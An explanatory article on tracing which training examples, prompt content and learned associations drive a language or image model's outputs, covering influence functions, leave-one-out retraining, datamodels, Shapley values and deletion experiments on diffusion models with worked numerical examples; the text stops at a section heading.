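# Tracing which past experiences and learned associations drive an AI system's decisions

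## What counts as a past experience in an AI system

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the text the model was trained on, the instructions and documents in its current input, and sometimes notes that software has saved from previous sessions. "Experience" here means any earlier input that can affect a later output, whether or not the system is aware.

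Several lines of research trace an output back to the experiences behind it. Training data attribution scores training examples by their effect on a given output. Context attribution does the same for parts of the prompt and for retrieved memories. Interpretability research examines the network itself for learned associations, which are links in the model's weights that make one pattern call up another, such as a city and its state. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses of training data attribution as selecting data, tracing facts to their source, attacking or defending models through their data, and pricing data for those who supply it. It also divides any attribution into the behaviour to explain, the unit that receives a score and the measure of influence. The unit may be a single token, a document, a group of documents or a whole domain such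 as news or computer code, though most studies score individual examples.

### The weights, the prompt and the memory store

WebGPT, an early question-answering system, drew on experience from three places. Its developers took GPT-3, which had already learned from a large body of text, and used human ratings to train it further to operate a text-based web browser. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system searches for sources and then answers with those sources in its prompt. A wrong answer could therefore come from a bad web page, from the way the question and the pages combined in the prompt, or from something GPT-3 had learned before this further training.

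A network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets them, and in most deployed systems nothing changes them afterwards. The weights contain no list of the documents that shaped them. Each document shifted many of the same numbers, and only the combined result remains. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, attributes two familiar failings to this form of storage. The model has no information about events after its training ended, and it can produce false statements where its evidence was thin, because it stores knowledge as probabilities instead of records.

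The prompt is everything the model receives for the current task: the user's question, the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. Its maximum length, the context window, reaches millions of tokens in some models. Text in the prompt does not change the model's weights. Liang and colleagues note that models tend to use the middle of a long prompt less than its beginning and end, so finding a sentence there does not prove that it had any effect.

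An external memory store is a database, a set of text files or a similar archive outside the network. Software searches it and copies the results into the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation when the archive consists of reference documents. A stored item affects an answer only through the prompt, so an item that the search missed did not directly affect that answer. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that summarise conversations into facts or episodes before saving them, so the model may later receive a summary containing errors that were not in the original conversation. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a larger context window does not make the store redundant, because it does not provide storage across sessions or a way to delete items and control access to them.

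How well a past experience can be traced depends heavily on where it is stored. Han and colleagues rate external stores strongest on provenance and deletion logs, and memory inside the model weakest on auditing and deletion. A log can show exactly which note the software retrieved, but not whether the note changed the answer. Han and colleagues likewise distinguish memory that a system merely recalls from memory that causally improves its later behaviour.

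Some designs fall between the categories. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) discusses adapters, small trained modules that engineers attach to a model whose weights stay fixed. Engineers can detach an adapter as they would a database, but its contents are as hard to read as any other weights. Surveys also differ on how to classify the cache of intermediate results that a model keeps while it processes a prompt. Han and colleagues group it with the weights, as internal memory, while Liang and colleagues group it with the prompt. Grouping it with the prompt suits attribution better because the cache, unlike the weights, changes with every input.

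### How training changes the weights

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss on one token is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, each entry stating how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance the other way:

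new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each training step. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and the batch gradient is the sum or average of the examples' gradients. Each example's contribution to that step is therefore well defined, but it becomes hard to trace once thousands of later steps build on the altered weights.

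Pre-training is the long first phase of training on general text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as exemplary answers to customer questions. In reinforcement learning, the model generates an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. GopherCITE, a system that answers questions with quotations from web pages, was trained with fine-tuning on highly rated samples and then reinforcement learning from human preferences. After reinforcement learning, a search of the original text corpus may miss the experience that mattered, because that experience was the model's own earlier output and its score.

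### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of similar layers. For each token in the input, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token and its position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it, as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes.

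Two kinds of component add information to a token's stream. Attention heads carry information between tokens. For the current token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then copies over a weighted blend of information from their streams. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one token's stream at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as refining and combining what the heads have gathered. In a sentence about Dallas, a head might copy information about "Dallas" to the position where the model must name a state, and MLP layers might turn that into a signal for "Texas".

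A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input. Its weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, so a learned association is always present in the weights but shows up in the activations only when a prompt triggers it. At any layer, the residual stream is the sum of the starting code and the outputs of all the components so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents this sum as the basis for splitting a computation into parts. The parts are not independent, though, because removing an early head changes what every later component that used its output computes.

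### Cause, support and mechanism

Worledge and colleagues use the example of a model that is asked for the diameter of the Moon and answers "3,475 kilometers". Asking for the source of this answer could mean several things.

It could be a request for a text that backs the answer up, which Worledge and colleagues call corroborative attribution. This requires comparing the source with the answer. The source may contain the answer word for word, paraphrase it, or logically imply it. An astronomy page can support an answer even if the page was never in the training data, and it would also support the same answer from another model. An accurate citation therefore helps a reader check the figure but provides very little evidence of why the model produced it.

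Contributive attribution concerns causes. A training document contributed if a model trained without it would have behaved differently, so the result depends on what counts as different. Worledge and colleagues propose comparing the meaning of the two answers. The document contributed if the model trained without it would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", which loses the exact figure, but not if it would answer "3,475,000 meters", which gives the same length. Earlier methods mostly compared the loss on the original wording, which can change considerably even when the meaning does not.

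The sources that support a model's output are not always the ones that influenced it, and vice versa. Worledge and colleagues point out that attribution methods sometimes flag training sources whose content is unrelated to the question. They suggest treating an output as possibly memorised when a training source matches it exactly and also had a large influence on it. Some uses need evidence of both support and influence. For example, a lawyer who generates a contract with a model wants to know that it complies with local law, and may also want to know whose contract it borrows from.

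The remaining sense of the request is about mechanism, meaning which associations were active inside the network as it produced the figure. A good answer would name components and activations, perhaps a head that links "diameter" to "Moon". It would not identify the documents that created the link, and a ranked list of documents would not show the computation. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate claims that need separate evidence. It also holds that explaining how data shaped a computation requires its own validated connection between data, internal representations and behaviour.

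### A worked example with three data points

Even with the causal question alone, and with a model of a single weight, "how much did this example count?" has more than one correct answer. Take three past examples, each an input x with a known answer y: (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7). The model is a straight line through the origin, y = wx, and fitting means choosing the slope w that minimises the sum of squared errors. The solution is

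w = (1×2 + 2×3 + 3×7) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 29/14 ≈ 2.07

For a new input x = 4 the prediction is 4 × 29/14, or about 8.29. Multiplying out the fraction splits this prediction exactly into a weighted sum of the three past answers, where each answer has the weight 4xᵢ/14:

8.29 ≈ 0.286 × 2 + 0.571 × 3 + 0.857 × 7

The third example supplies 6.0 of the 8.29, nearly three quarters. Refitting the line without it lowers the slope to 8/5 = 1.6 and the prediction to 6.4, a drop of only 1.89.

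| Past example | Weight | Share of the prediction | Change in the prediction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.286 | 0.571 | +0.02 |
| (2, 3) | 0.571 | 1.714 | +0.91 |
| (3, 7) | 0.857 | 6.000 | −1.89 |

Both columns are correct. When the third example is removed, the weights of the other two rise to 0.8 and 1.6, and their combined share grows from 2.29 to 6.4. The removal effect therefore measures only what the third example added beyond what the others already implied. They imply an answer of 4.8 at x = 3, but the actual answer was 7. Multiplying the difference of 2.2 by the third example's weight of 0.857 gives its removal effect of 1.89. If the third answer had been 4.8, the example would still have supplied the largest share of the prediction, but removing it would not have changed the prediction. The first two examples have positive shares but negative removal effects,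 because including either one lowers the prediction.

Giving the third example slightly more weight in the fit raises the prediction at a rate of 0.67 per unit of weight. Influence functions estimate this kind of quantity, while leave-one-out effects correspond to the 1.89. The three figures for this one example are therefore 6.0, 1.89 and 0.67. Matlin and colleagues warn that removing data, reweighting it and replacing it are distinct hypothetical changes, and that an estimate for one does not justify a conclusion about another.

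Exact weighted sums of this kind also exist for models much more complex than a straight line. *LGB+* (2026), a paper on macroeconomic forecasting, applies them to forecasts that combine a linear part with decision trees. In one forecast, the four quarters from spring 2008 to early 2009 receive a weight of 0.350, the largest of any four-quarter period.

### Why a deep network offers no such sum

The weights 0.286, 0.571 and 0.857 depend only on the inputs, so anyone who has the data can compute them without knowing how the fitting proceeded. For a deep network, a finished model and its training set are not enough to do the same.

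A more complicated sum does exist. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that, as the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the final output for an input x approaches

initial output + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

with one term for every training example xᵢ. The factor K measures similarity in a particular sense. At each moment of training one takes the gradient of the model's output at x and at xᵢ and multiplies the two entry by entry, then adds up the products. The total is large if a change of weights that moves one output also moves the other. K accumulates these totals over the whole of training. The factor aᵢ reflects how strongly the loss on example i was pushing its output up or down along the way, and unlike the weights of an ordinary method of this type, it depends on the new input x.

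For a linear model, the similarity is the product of the two inputs and never changes. In a deep network it changes at every step, because the gradients depend on the current weights, which all the other examples have been changing. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for infinitely small steps and obtained an exact sum for classification networks of ordinary size. The calculation requires the weights at every training step and the gradients of the training examples at those weights, and was carried out for small image classifiers. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extended the result to random batches and to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. This extension applies to the expected output and has a small error that depends on the learning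 rate.

Such a sum records each example's contribution during one training run, and these contributions can change even when their total doesn't. In the regression, the line with the best slope lies above the first two answers and below the third, so the third example pulls the slope up and the other two together pull it down by the same amount. Further training leaves the model unchanged, but in Domingos's accounting the third example's contribution keeps growing while the other two keep shrinking. Two runs of different lengths can therefore end in practically the same model and give its examples quite different credit.

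In a deep network, the examples also alter one another's effects. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an early document about quantum computing, which has less influence on the final model if many similar documents follow than if few do, because the later ones could teach the same concepts. Two identical copies of a document can have different effects only because they came at different points in training. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) explains that training on batch A and then B also produces different weights from training on B and then A, because the first update changes the weights at which the second gradient is computed.

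A training example's measured influence also depends on chance. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) varied the random starting weights and the order of the data while keeping the other settings fixed, and found that influence scores were very sensitive to both, including scores computed by removing examples and retraining. An example's effect on "the model" therefore has to mean either its effect in one training run or its average effect over many runs, and the two can differ.

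## Retraining without an experience

The most direct test of whether a training example mattered is to train the model again without it. Researchers keep the network's design, the training procedure and the rest of the data the same, then compare the two models' outputs. If the outputs differ by more than chance variation between training runs would explain, the example influenced them. Most other methods of training data attribution try to estimate the result of this experiment without running it.

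The leave-one-out effect of an example is the difference

output after training on all the data − output after training on all the data except that example

The output has to be a number, such as the loss on a test sentence or the probability of a particular answer. In the earlier three-point regression, the output was the prediction, and the third point had a leave-one-out effect of 1.89 on it.

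Measuring this effect for each of N examples takes N extra training runs. Researchers can also remove a whole group, such as every page from one website or every painting by one artist, and retrain once per group. Even that usually takes too much computation for a large image generator. *GUDA*, a method for such models, briefly trains the finished model further to imitate one trained without the group. This takes less computation but only estimates what retraining would give.

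Keeping the rest of the data the same is also hard when a system gathers its own data, as in reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing one experience can change what the learner does next, and so which experiences it has afterwards. Retraining on the recorded data without that experience would miss this part of the effect.

### Two documents and one fact

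Suppose only two documents in a training set, A and B, are relevant to a certain question. A trained model scores 1 if it answers the question correctly and 0 if not, and a model trained on neither document scores 0.

If documents A and B each state the answer in full, a model trained without A still learns the answer from B. A therefore has a leave-one-out effect of 1 − 1 = 0, and so does B. Redundancy means that several examples teach the same thing, so removing any one of them changes little.

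Suppose instead that A names the founder of a company, B gives that person's birthplace, and the question is where the company's founder was born. Both documents are necessary, so removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, and each has an effect of 1. The two effects add up to 2, although the documents together raised the output by only 1.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, always adds up to the right total. Imagine building the training set one document at a time, training a fresh model after each addition and crediting the new document with the change. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. Two documents have only two orders, so

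Shapley value of A = ½ × (output with A alone − output with neither) + ½ × (output with both − output with B alone)

If either document is enough, this is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½. If both are necessary, it is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½. The calculation for B is the same.

| | Either document is enough | Both documents are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of each document | 0 | 1 |
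| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each document | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

The interaction in the last row is the gain from having both documents, minus the gain from A alone and the gain from B alone.

Deleting A will make the model forget the answer if both documents are necessary, but not if either is enough. The Shapley values are identical in the two cases, so they cannot be used to predict the result. The leave-one-out effects do differ, but when either document is enough, A's effect is 0, the same as that of a document unrelated to the question. Showing how examples interact requires more than one score per example, such as a score for each pair, and a set of 50,000 examples has about 1.25 billion pairs.

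Most attribution methods nevertheless give each example a single score. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) observe in *TRAK* that the vast majority are additive, meaning they treat a group's importance as the sum of its members' scores. For the two documents, adding up the leave-one-out effects gives 0 or 2, but the true effect of removing both is 1 in either case.

### Predicting a model from its training set

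How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly real training examples interact. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, tested this on a very large scale with image classifiers. A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts how a model will treat one chosen test image, using only the list of examples in its training set:

predicted output = θ₀ + θ₁b₁ + θ₂b₂ + … + θₙbₙ

Here bᵢ is 1 if example i is in the training set and 0 otherwise, and the weight θᵢ is that example's score. To find the weights, the researchers drew a random subset of the data, trained a network on it and recorded the network's output on the test image. They repeated this many times and fitted the formula by linear regression, with a penalty that sets small weights to zero.

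Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The output was the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means the network chose the wrong class. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data, at 17 seconds each. Including runs with other subset sizes and on a dataset of satellite images, they trained about four million networks. They used the same networks for every test image, so producing 10,000 datamodels took little more computation than producing one.

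For new random halves of CIFAR-10, the linear formula's predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margin of 100 networks trained on each half. This figure pools many test images, so part of the agreement arises only because some images are easier than others. But Ilyas and colleagues also show a strong linear relation within single images.

Removing deliberately chosen groups is a harder test, because the formula was fitted only to random subsets. For each test image, the researchers removed 30 groups of 10 to 1,280 training images, chosen by their datamodel weights, by other attribution scores or by similarity to the test image. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images.

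They also used datamodels to look for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify a test image on average. For about half of 300 test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Retraining confirmed the mistake in over 90% of the 300 cases. A classification can therefore stay the same when any one image is removed and still depend on a few dozen. This can happen even if each removed image lowers the margin by a small, steady amount, because the predicted class doesn't change until the margin passes zero. Whether removing an example has an effect therefore depends partly on whether one measures the predicted class or the margin.

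### Scoring other methods against retraining

Datamodels are too expensive for most uses. Park and colleagues note that accurate ones can take tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models, and they treat datamodels as a kind of ideal against which to judge cheaper methods. For that purpose they introduced the linear datamodeling score, which has since become a standard test. In their experiments it worked as follows:

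1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training data.
2. Train five models on each subset and average their outputs on a test example.
3. For each subset, add up the scores that the attribution method gives to the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
4. Rank the 100 subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
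5. Repeat for 2,000 test examples and take the average.

A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means its predictions are no better than chance. Because the score compares only rankings, a method can do well even if it gets the size of every effect wrong. The score is also a better test of predictions about groups of examples than about single examples, because the subsets being compared differ by thousands of examples.

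Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, identified what a linear formula omits. They split the output into a constant, a part for each individual example, and parts that depend on two or more examples together. The average squared error of the best linear formula equals the total squared size of these joint parts.

The two documents from before show what this means. If each random training set includes A and B with probability one half, the best linear formulas are

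either document is enough: 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b
both documents are necessary: −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b

where a and b are 1 or 0 depending on whether the document is present. The weights are again one half in both cases, and only the constant differs. When either document is enough, the formula predicts 0.25 with neither document, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, while the true outputs are 0, 1 and 1. The error is always 0.25, and a third of the variation in the output remains unexplained.

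The weights also depend on how large the random training sets are, because each document's weight is its average effect across sets that randomly include or leave out the other document. If the sets include each document with probability 0.9, the weight of A falls to 0.1 when either document is enough and rises to 0.9 when both are necessary. As the sets approach the full dataset, these weights approach the leave-one-out effects of 0 and 1. Ilyas and colleagues likewise found that datamodels fitted to subsets of different sizes were better at predicting different kinds of removal.

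The failure becomes severe with more copies. Suppose that ten documents each state the full answer, and that each random training set includes each document with probability one half. A document makes a difference only if the other nine are absent, which has a probability of 1 in 512. Adding the ten weights gives a predicted drop of about 0.02 when all ten documents are removed, but the output actually falls from 1 to 0. Saunshi and colleagues identify simple settings of this sort in which the error from adding individual effects grows exponentially with the size of the group.

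Image classifiers evidently do not behave like this most of the time. Saunshi and colleagues attribute this to stability. Two random training sets with a common core tend to produce similar outputs, which limits how much interactions can affect the output. In a test on 1,000 images, about 44% had a stability above 0.9, where the maximum is 1. Stability was low for images near the decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero, and the linear fit was also worse there. Part of this pattern comes from the stability measure itself, which divides by the squared size of the output and so favours confident predictions. The worse fit is still a limitation, because a small change in the data can reverse a borderline decision.

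### Effects smaller than the noise

If the random variation between training runs is larger than the effect of removing an example, comparing one run with the example to one run without it gives almost no information about that effect.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often this happens. They used two tiny training sets, one of 150 handwritten digits and one of 500 CIFAR-10 images, so they could examine every pair of training and test images. For each training image, they compared 50 versions of a small network trained with it to 50 trained without it, with each set of 50 taken from ten runs. They then tested whether the average effect differed from zero.

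Such a test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the true average were zero. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. With random starting weights, the average p-value for leave-one-out effects was 0.33 on the digits and 0.69 on CIFAR-10. When only the batch order varied, the averages were 0.025 and 0.49. Most single-image effects on CIFAR-10 were therefore indistinguishable from noise, even though each image made up a five-hundredth of the training set. Few pairs showed a consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs.

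*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) draws a different conclusion from the same problem. It treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and defines an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is left out. On this view, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", and the remedy is more runs. If the standard deviation of outputs between runs is ten times an example's effect, it takes about 1,800 runs with the example and 1,800 without it to reduce the estimate's standard error to a third of the effect.

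Researchers can reduce the noise by pairing each run that leaves out an example with a run on the full data that has the same starting weights and, apart from the missing example, the same batches. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment that used this method on 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text. Measuring the effects of 50 examples with 50 random seeds still took 2,550 training runs.

Comparing whole distributions also reveals effects that comparing averages would miss. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one data point whose removal shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a neighbouring point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. In a handwritten digit task, they also found images whose removal changed the variance of the output but had little effect on its mean.

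*f-INE* (2025) also defines influence across many runs, and reports that three widely used attribution methods give inconsistent scores when only the order of the data changes. However, such a definition may not explain why one deployed model gave a particular answer.

Noise distorts the linear datamodeling score as well. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that, for ordinary correlation,

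measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of runs per subset and λ is the variance due to random training divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. They estimated λ at 3.43 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, 0.19 for a language model that judges whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for the small language model GPT-2. On CIFAR-10, chance therefore caused more than three times as much variation as the choice of training data. With five runs per subset, a method whose true correlation is 0.50 would measure 0.39 on CIFAR-10, but 0.49 and 0.48 on the two language tasks. Part of an apparent difference between methods or tasks may thus be noise. Vary and colleagues propose estimating λ from as few as two runs per subset and correcting for it, which gave the same accuracy as the usual five-run procedure with two to five times fewer training runs.

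Removing a single example remains the hardest case. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that the score drops sharply when each subset lacks only one example, and suggests that such a small effect may be difficult to measure reliably. A low score in this case does not show that the attribution method is wrong.

### Switching off a source in an image generator

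Researchers can avoid most of the retraining by building a model from which they can later remove any source. Dai and Gifford did this in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (2026), using a technique they introduced in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). They worked with diffusion models, which produce an image by removing random noise step by step. Their generator is an ensemble of diffusion models, each trained separately on a different but overlapping part of the data, and it averages the models' predictions at every step. To delete a source, the researchers switch off every model trained on it and generate the image again from the same noise and prompt.

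For this to work, every other source must remain in at least one active component. Four components form six possible pairs, so up to six sources can each have their own pair. If a painting is in components 1 and 2, switching them off leaves 3 and 4, and every other painting is in at least one of those because its pair is different. With 20 components and each source in ten of them, there would be enough combinations for 184,756 sources, while ordinary retraining would need a separate model for each source.

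MIT's *When AI art has no author* presents this as the first exact method for efficient deletion on a large scale. The deletion is exact for the ensemble because no active component was trained on the deleted source. However, the ensemble may not respond to deletion as an ordinary model would. Switching off components also removes some of the influence of other sources, which could exaggerate the change. The full ensemble also contains components that were never trained on the source, which could make the change smaller.

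Dai and Gifford's main measure, the counterfactual radius, is the largest difference between a generated image and the versions generated with each source removed in turn. A small radius means that removing any single source didn't change the image much. They measured the difference mainly by comparing pixels and by comparing the images' content with OpenCLIP, a model that represents images by their meaning. Two further measures gave similar results.

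They trained 24 ensembles on subsets of 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections, which included handwritten digits, clothing, faces and art. In 16 ensembles a source was a single image, in six it was every image of one person, and in two it was every work by one artist. For each ensemble they generated between 25 and 100 images and calculated the average radius.

The radius shrank as the training set grew, a pattern that Dai and Gifford call attribution decay. A power law fitted to the 24 averages accounted for 85% of the variation in the pixel measure and 59% in the content measure. The decline also appeared separately for images, persons and artists. It occurred even though a larger training set offers more sources to remove, and so more chances to find one with a large effect. In one example, the researchers generated an image with an ensemble trained on the work of 744 artists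 and displayed it beside the 744 versions that result from leaving out one artist at a time.

Several checks addressed other explanations:

- To rule out an effect of the ensemble design, they retrained ordinary diffusion models on 256 and on 1,024 handwritten digits, leaving out one image each time. This took 1,282 models, and the radius again fell with the larger set.
- A single image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, which could by itself explain the decline. They therefore divided the digits into 96 random groups and removed one group at a time, so that the share stayed constant. The radius still fell between 256 and 8,192 images.
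- Images in the small sets had usually appeared more often during training. The decline persisted when every image in a set of 10,627 faces and in one of 162,770 appeared equally often.
- It also held for models that generate images from a text prompt or a class label.

The retraining check matters most because it does not rely on the ensemble, but it covers only small sets of simple images. The evidence for the larger sets comes only from ensembles.

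When pixel values are continuous, tiny fluctuations make a radius of exactly zero practically impossible. Dai and Gifford therefore trained one ensemble on digits made only of black and white pixels. Of 3,731 generated images, 14 stayed the same in every pixel no matter which training image the researchers removed.

They also tested the common shortcut of crediting a generated image to the most similar image in the training set. They reasoned that if the credited source was really responsible, removing it should change the generated image enough for the match to disappear. Their false attribution rate is the share of matches that remain after removing the credited source, divided by the share that remain after removing a random other source. If these shares were 60% and 80%, for example, the rate would be 75%.

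One image generated by an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's work produced a clearly different image. With 50,000 artworks, another generated image most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left it largely unchanged. The false attribution rate rose with the size of the training set. To separate the effect of size from differences between collections, the researchers trained 62 ensembles of increasing size on the digits and another 62 on the clothing images. The rate rose almost without interruption in both series, though at different speeds. When the training set is large, visual similarity is therefore weak evidence that a training image caused the output.

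### What the decay result covers

Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution to a single source is practically impossible for current diffusion models. Their largest training set had 162,770 images, while some commercial generators use around a billion, so the claim relies on the trend continuing beyond the sizes they tested. The claim also covers only image generators. They expect the same decay in other kinds of model but did not test any.

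The result describes typical outputs and does not rule out memorisation. Earlier research that the paper cites found that even models trained on about a billion images produce near-identical copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million. Such a copy may well depend on a single source.

The result also does not rule out attribution to larger groups. Dai and Gifford point out that most attribution methods pass their tests because those tests remove large amounts of influential data. This explains how the methods can succeed even though single sources have little effect. Ilyas and colleagues found that removing a few dozen well-chosen images was often enough to change a classification, which fits this explanation.

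### Whether a replaceable source is still responsible

Dai and Gifford define a generated image as attributable to a source if the model would have produced a different image without that source. When documents A and B each state the answer in full, neither counts as responsible under this definition, although the model would not have learned the answer if both were removed. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination. A model can depend strongly on a group of sources even when no single source was necessary.

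Dai and Gifford also conjecture that redundancy explains attribution decay: the features a model relies on recur many times across the training set, so other images make up for a missing one. If so, removing near-duplicates from the data could make outputs easier to attribute. They did not run this experiment, and their test with 96 random groups cannot replace it, because random groups resemble one another and the remaining 95 can easily make up for the loss of one. Removing a group of images that share something rare might have a much larger effect. Tests that plant known facts in the training text of language models address redundancy more directly.

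The same problem affects the false attribution rate. If a generated landscape resembles ten almost identical paintings, removing the closest one may leave the landscape unchanged, and the method would then count the match as false. The model may still have learned this kind of scene partly from that painting, even though the painting was not necessary.

Whether to call a replaceable source responsible depends on the purpose. For privacy, necessity is a reasonable standard. If a generated face would have looked the same without any one person's photographs, it reveals little about that person, which Dai and Gifford regard as a natural benefit of large training sets. But deleting one person's photographs will then do little to stop the model from generating similar faces.

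Necessity is a poor standard for paying artists. If every artist's leave-one-out effect is close to zero, payments based on it would be too, even if the generator could not have produced its images without the artists' work as a whole. The Shapley value avoids this by dividing the whole gain, so A and B would each receive half.

Copyright raises a similar difficulty. Dai and Gifford note that a developer might use unattributability to dispute that it had access to a work, a key element in proving infringement. The developer could repeat the argument for each artist in turn and so deny depending on any of them. Testing that claim would require removing the artists as a group rather than one at a time.

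Retraining also doesn't show which of two redundant documents the model learned from. Suppose A came first in training and brought the loss on the answer close to zero. B's gradient would then have been small, so B would have changed the weights very little. In that run, the model learned the fact almost entirely from A, but both leave-one-out effects are 0 because the model would have learned the fact from either document alone.

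## Estimating influence from gradients

Retraining studies take hundreds or thousands of training runs, which is impractical for a large language model. Gradient-based methods instead estimate a training example's effect from one trained model, or from the record of one training run. Most of them build on the influence function, a formula that estimates the effect of giving an example slightly more or less weight in training. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017 (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*).

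### Deriving the influence function

Let θ stand for a model's weights, L(θ) for its total loss on the training set and ℓₘ(θ) for its loss on one example m. Suppose that example m receives a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimises

L(θ) + ε ℓₘ(θ)

The derivation takes four steps:

1. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓₘ(θ) = 0.
2. A small change in ε moves the minimum, and the equation must hold at the new minimum too. Differentiating it with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H(dθ/dε) + ∇ℓₘ = 0. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the trained weights.
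3. Solving for the movement of the weights gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓₘ.
4. An output f, such as the loss on a test sentence, changes by the movement of the weights times its own gradient: df/dε = −∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓₘ.

Removing the example means setting ε to −1, so the estimated effect is ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓₘ. Many papers average the loss over N examples instead of summing it. Removal then corresponds to ε = −1/N, and the estimate is the same.

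A training example's gradient gives the direction and strength of its pull on the weights, and the inverse Hessian converts this pull into how far the weights move. The same pull moves the weights less in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving that way quickly raises the loss on the other examples.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. It also uses only the rate of change at ε = 0. Removal changes ε from 0 to −1, and the formula treats that rate as constant over the whole step.

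### The error in the three-point regression

The earlier regression meets the first two assumptions exactly, so any error in it must come from the straight line. The loss on the third point is (7 − 3w)², and its derivative at the fitted slope of 29/14 is −4.71. The second derivative of the total loss is 2 × (1 + 4 + 9) = 28. The output is the prediction 4w, whose derivative is 4. The formula therefore gives

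df/dε = −4 × (−4.71) / 28 = 0.67

The estimated effect of removing the third point is −0.67, but refitting the line lowers the prediction by 1.89.

| Removed example | Leverage | Estimated effect | True effect | True ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1/14 | +0.020 | +0.022 | 1.08 |
| (2, 3) | 4/14 | +0.65 | +0.91 | 1.4 |
| (3, 7) | 9/14 | −0.67 | −1.89 | 2.8 |

A point's leverage is the share of the total curvature it supplies, here x² divided by the sum of all the x². The error factor is always 1/(1 − leverage), which for the third point is 1/(1 − 9/14) = 2.8. The formula divides by 28, the curvature with all three points. Without the third point the curvature is 10, and dividing by 10 gives exactly −1.89. The estimates also make the second and third points look almost equally important, although removing the third has about twice the effect.

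The leverages in a linear regression add up to the number of fitted parameters. With a million examples and ten parameters, most leverages are tiny, so the formula is nearly exact. Large neural networks often have more weights than training examples, so we can't assume the formula is nearly exact for them.

Redundancy makes the error worse. If the data contain the point (3, 7) twice, the prediction is 8.70, and removing both copies lowers it by 2.30. The formula gives −0.25 for each copy, or −0.50 for the pair. The second copy pulls the line closer to the point, which shrinks the gradient of both copies. Similarly, after a model learns the same fact from two documents, the gradients for that fact are close to zero in both, so an estimate from the finished model can assign little influence to either.

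### EK-FAC

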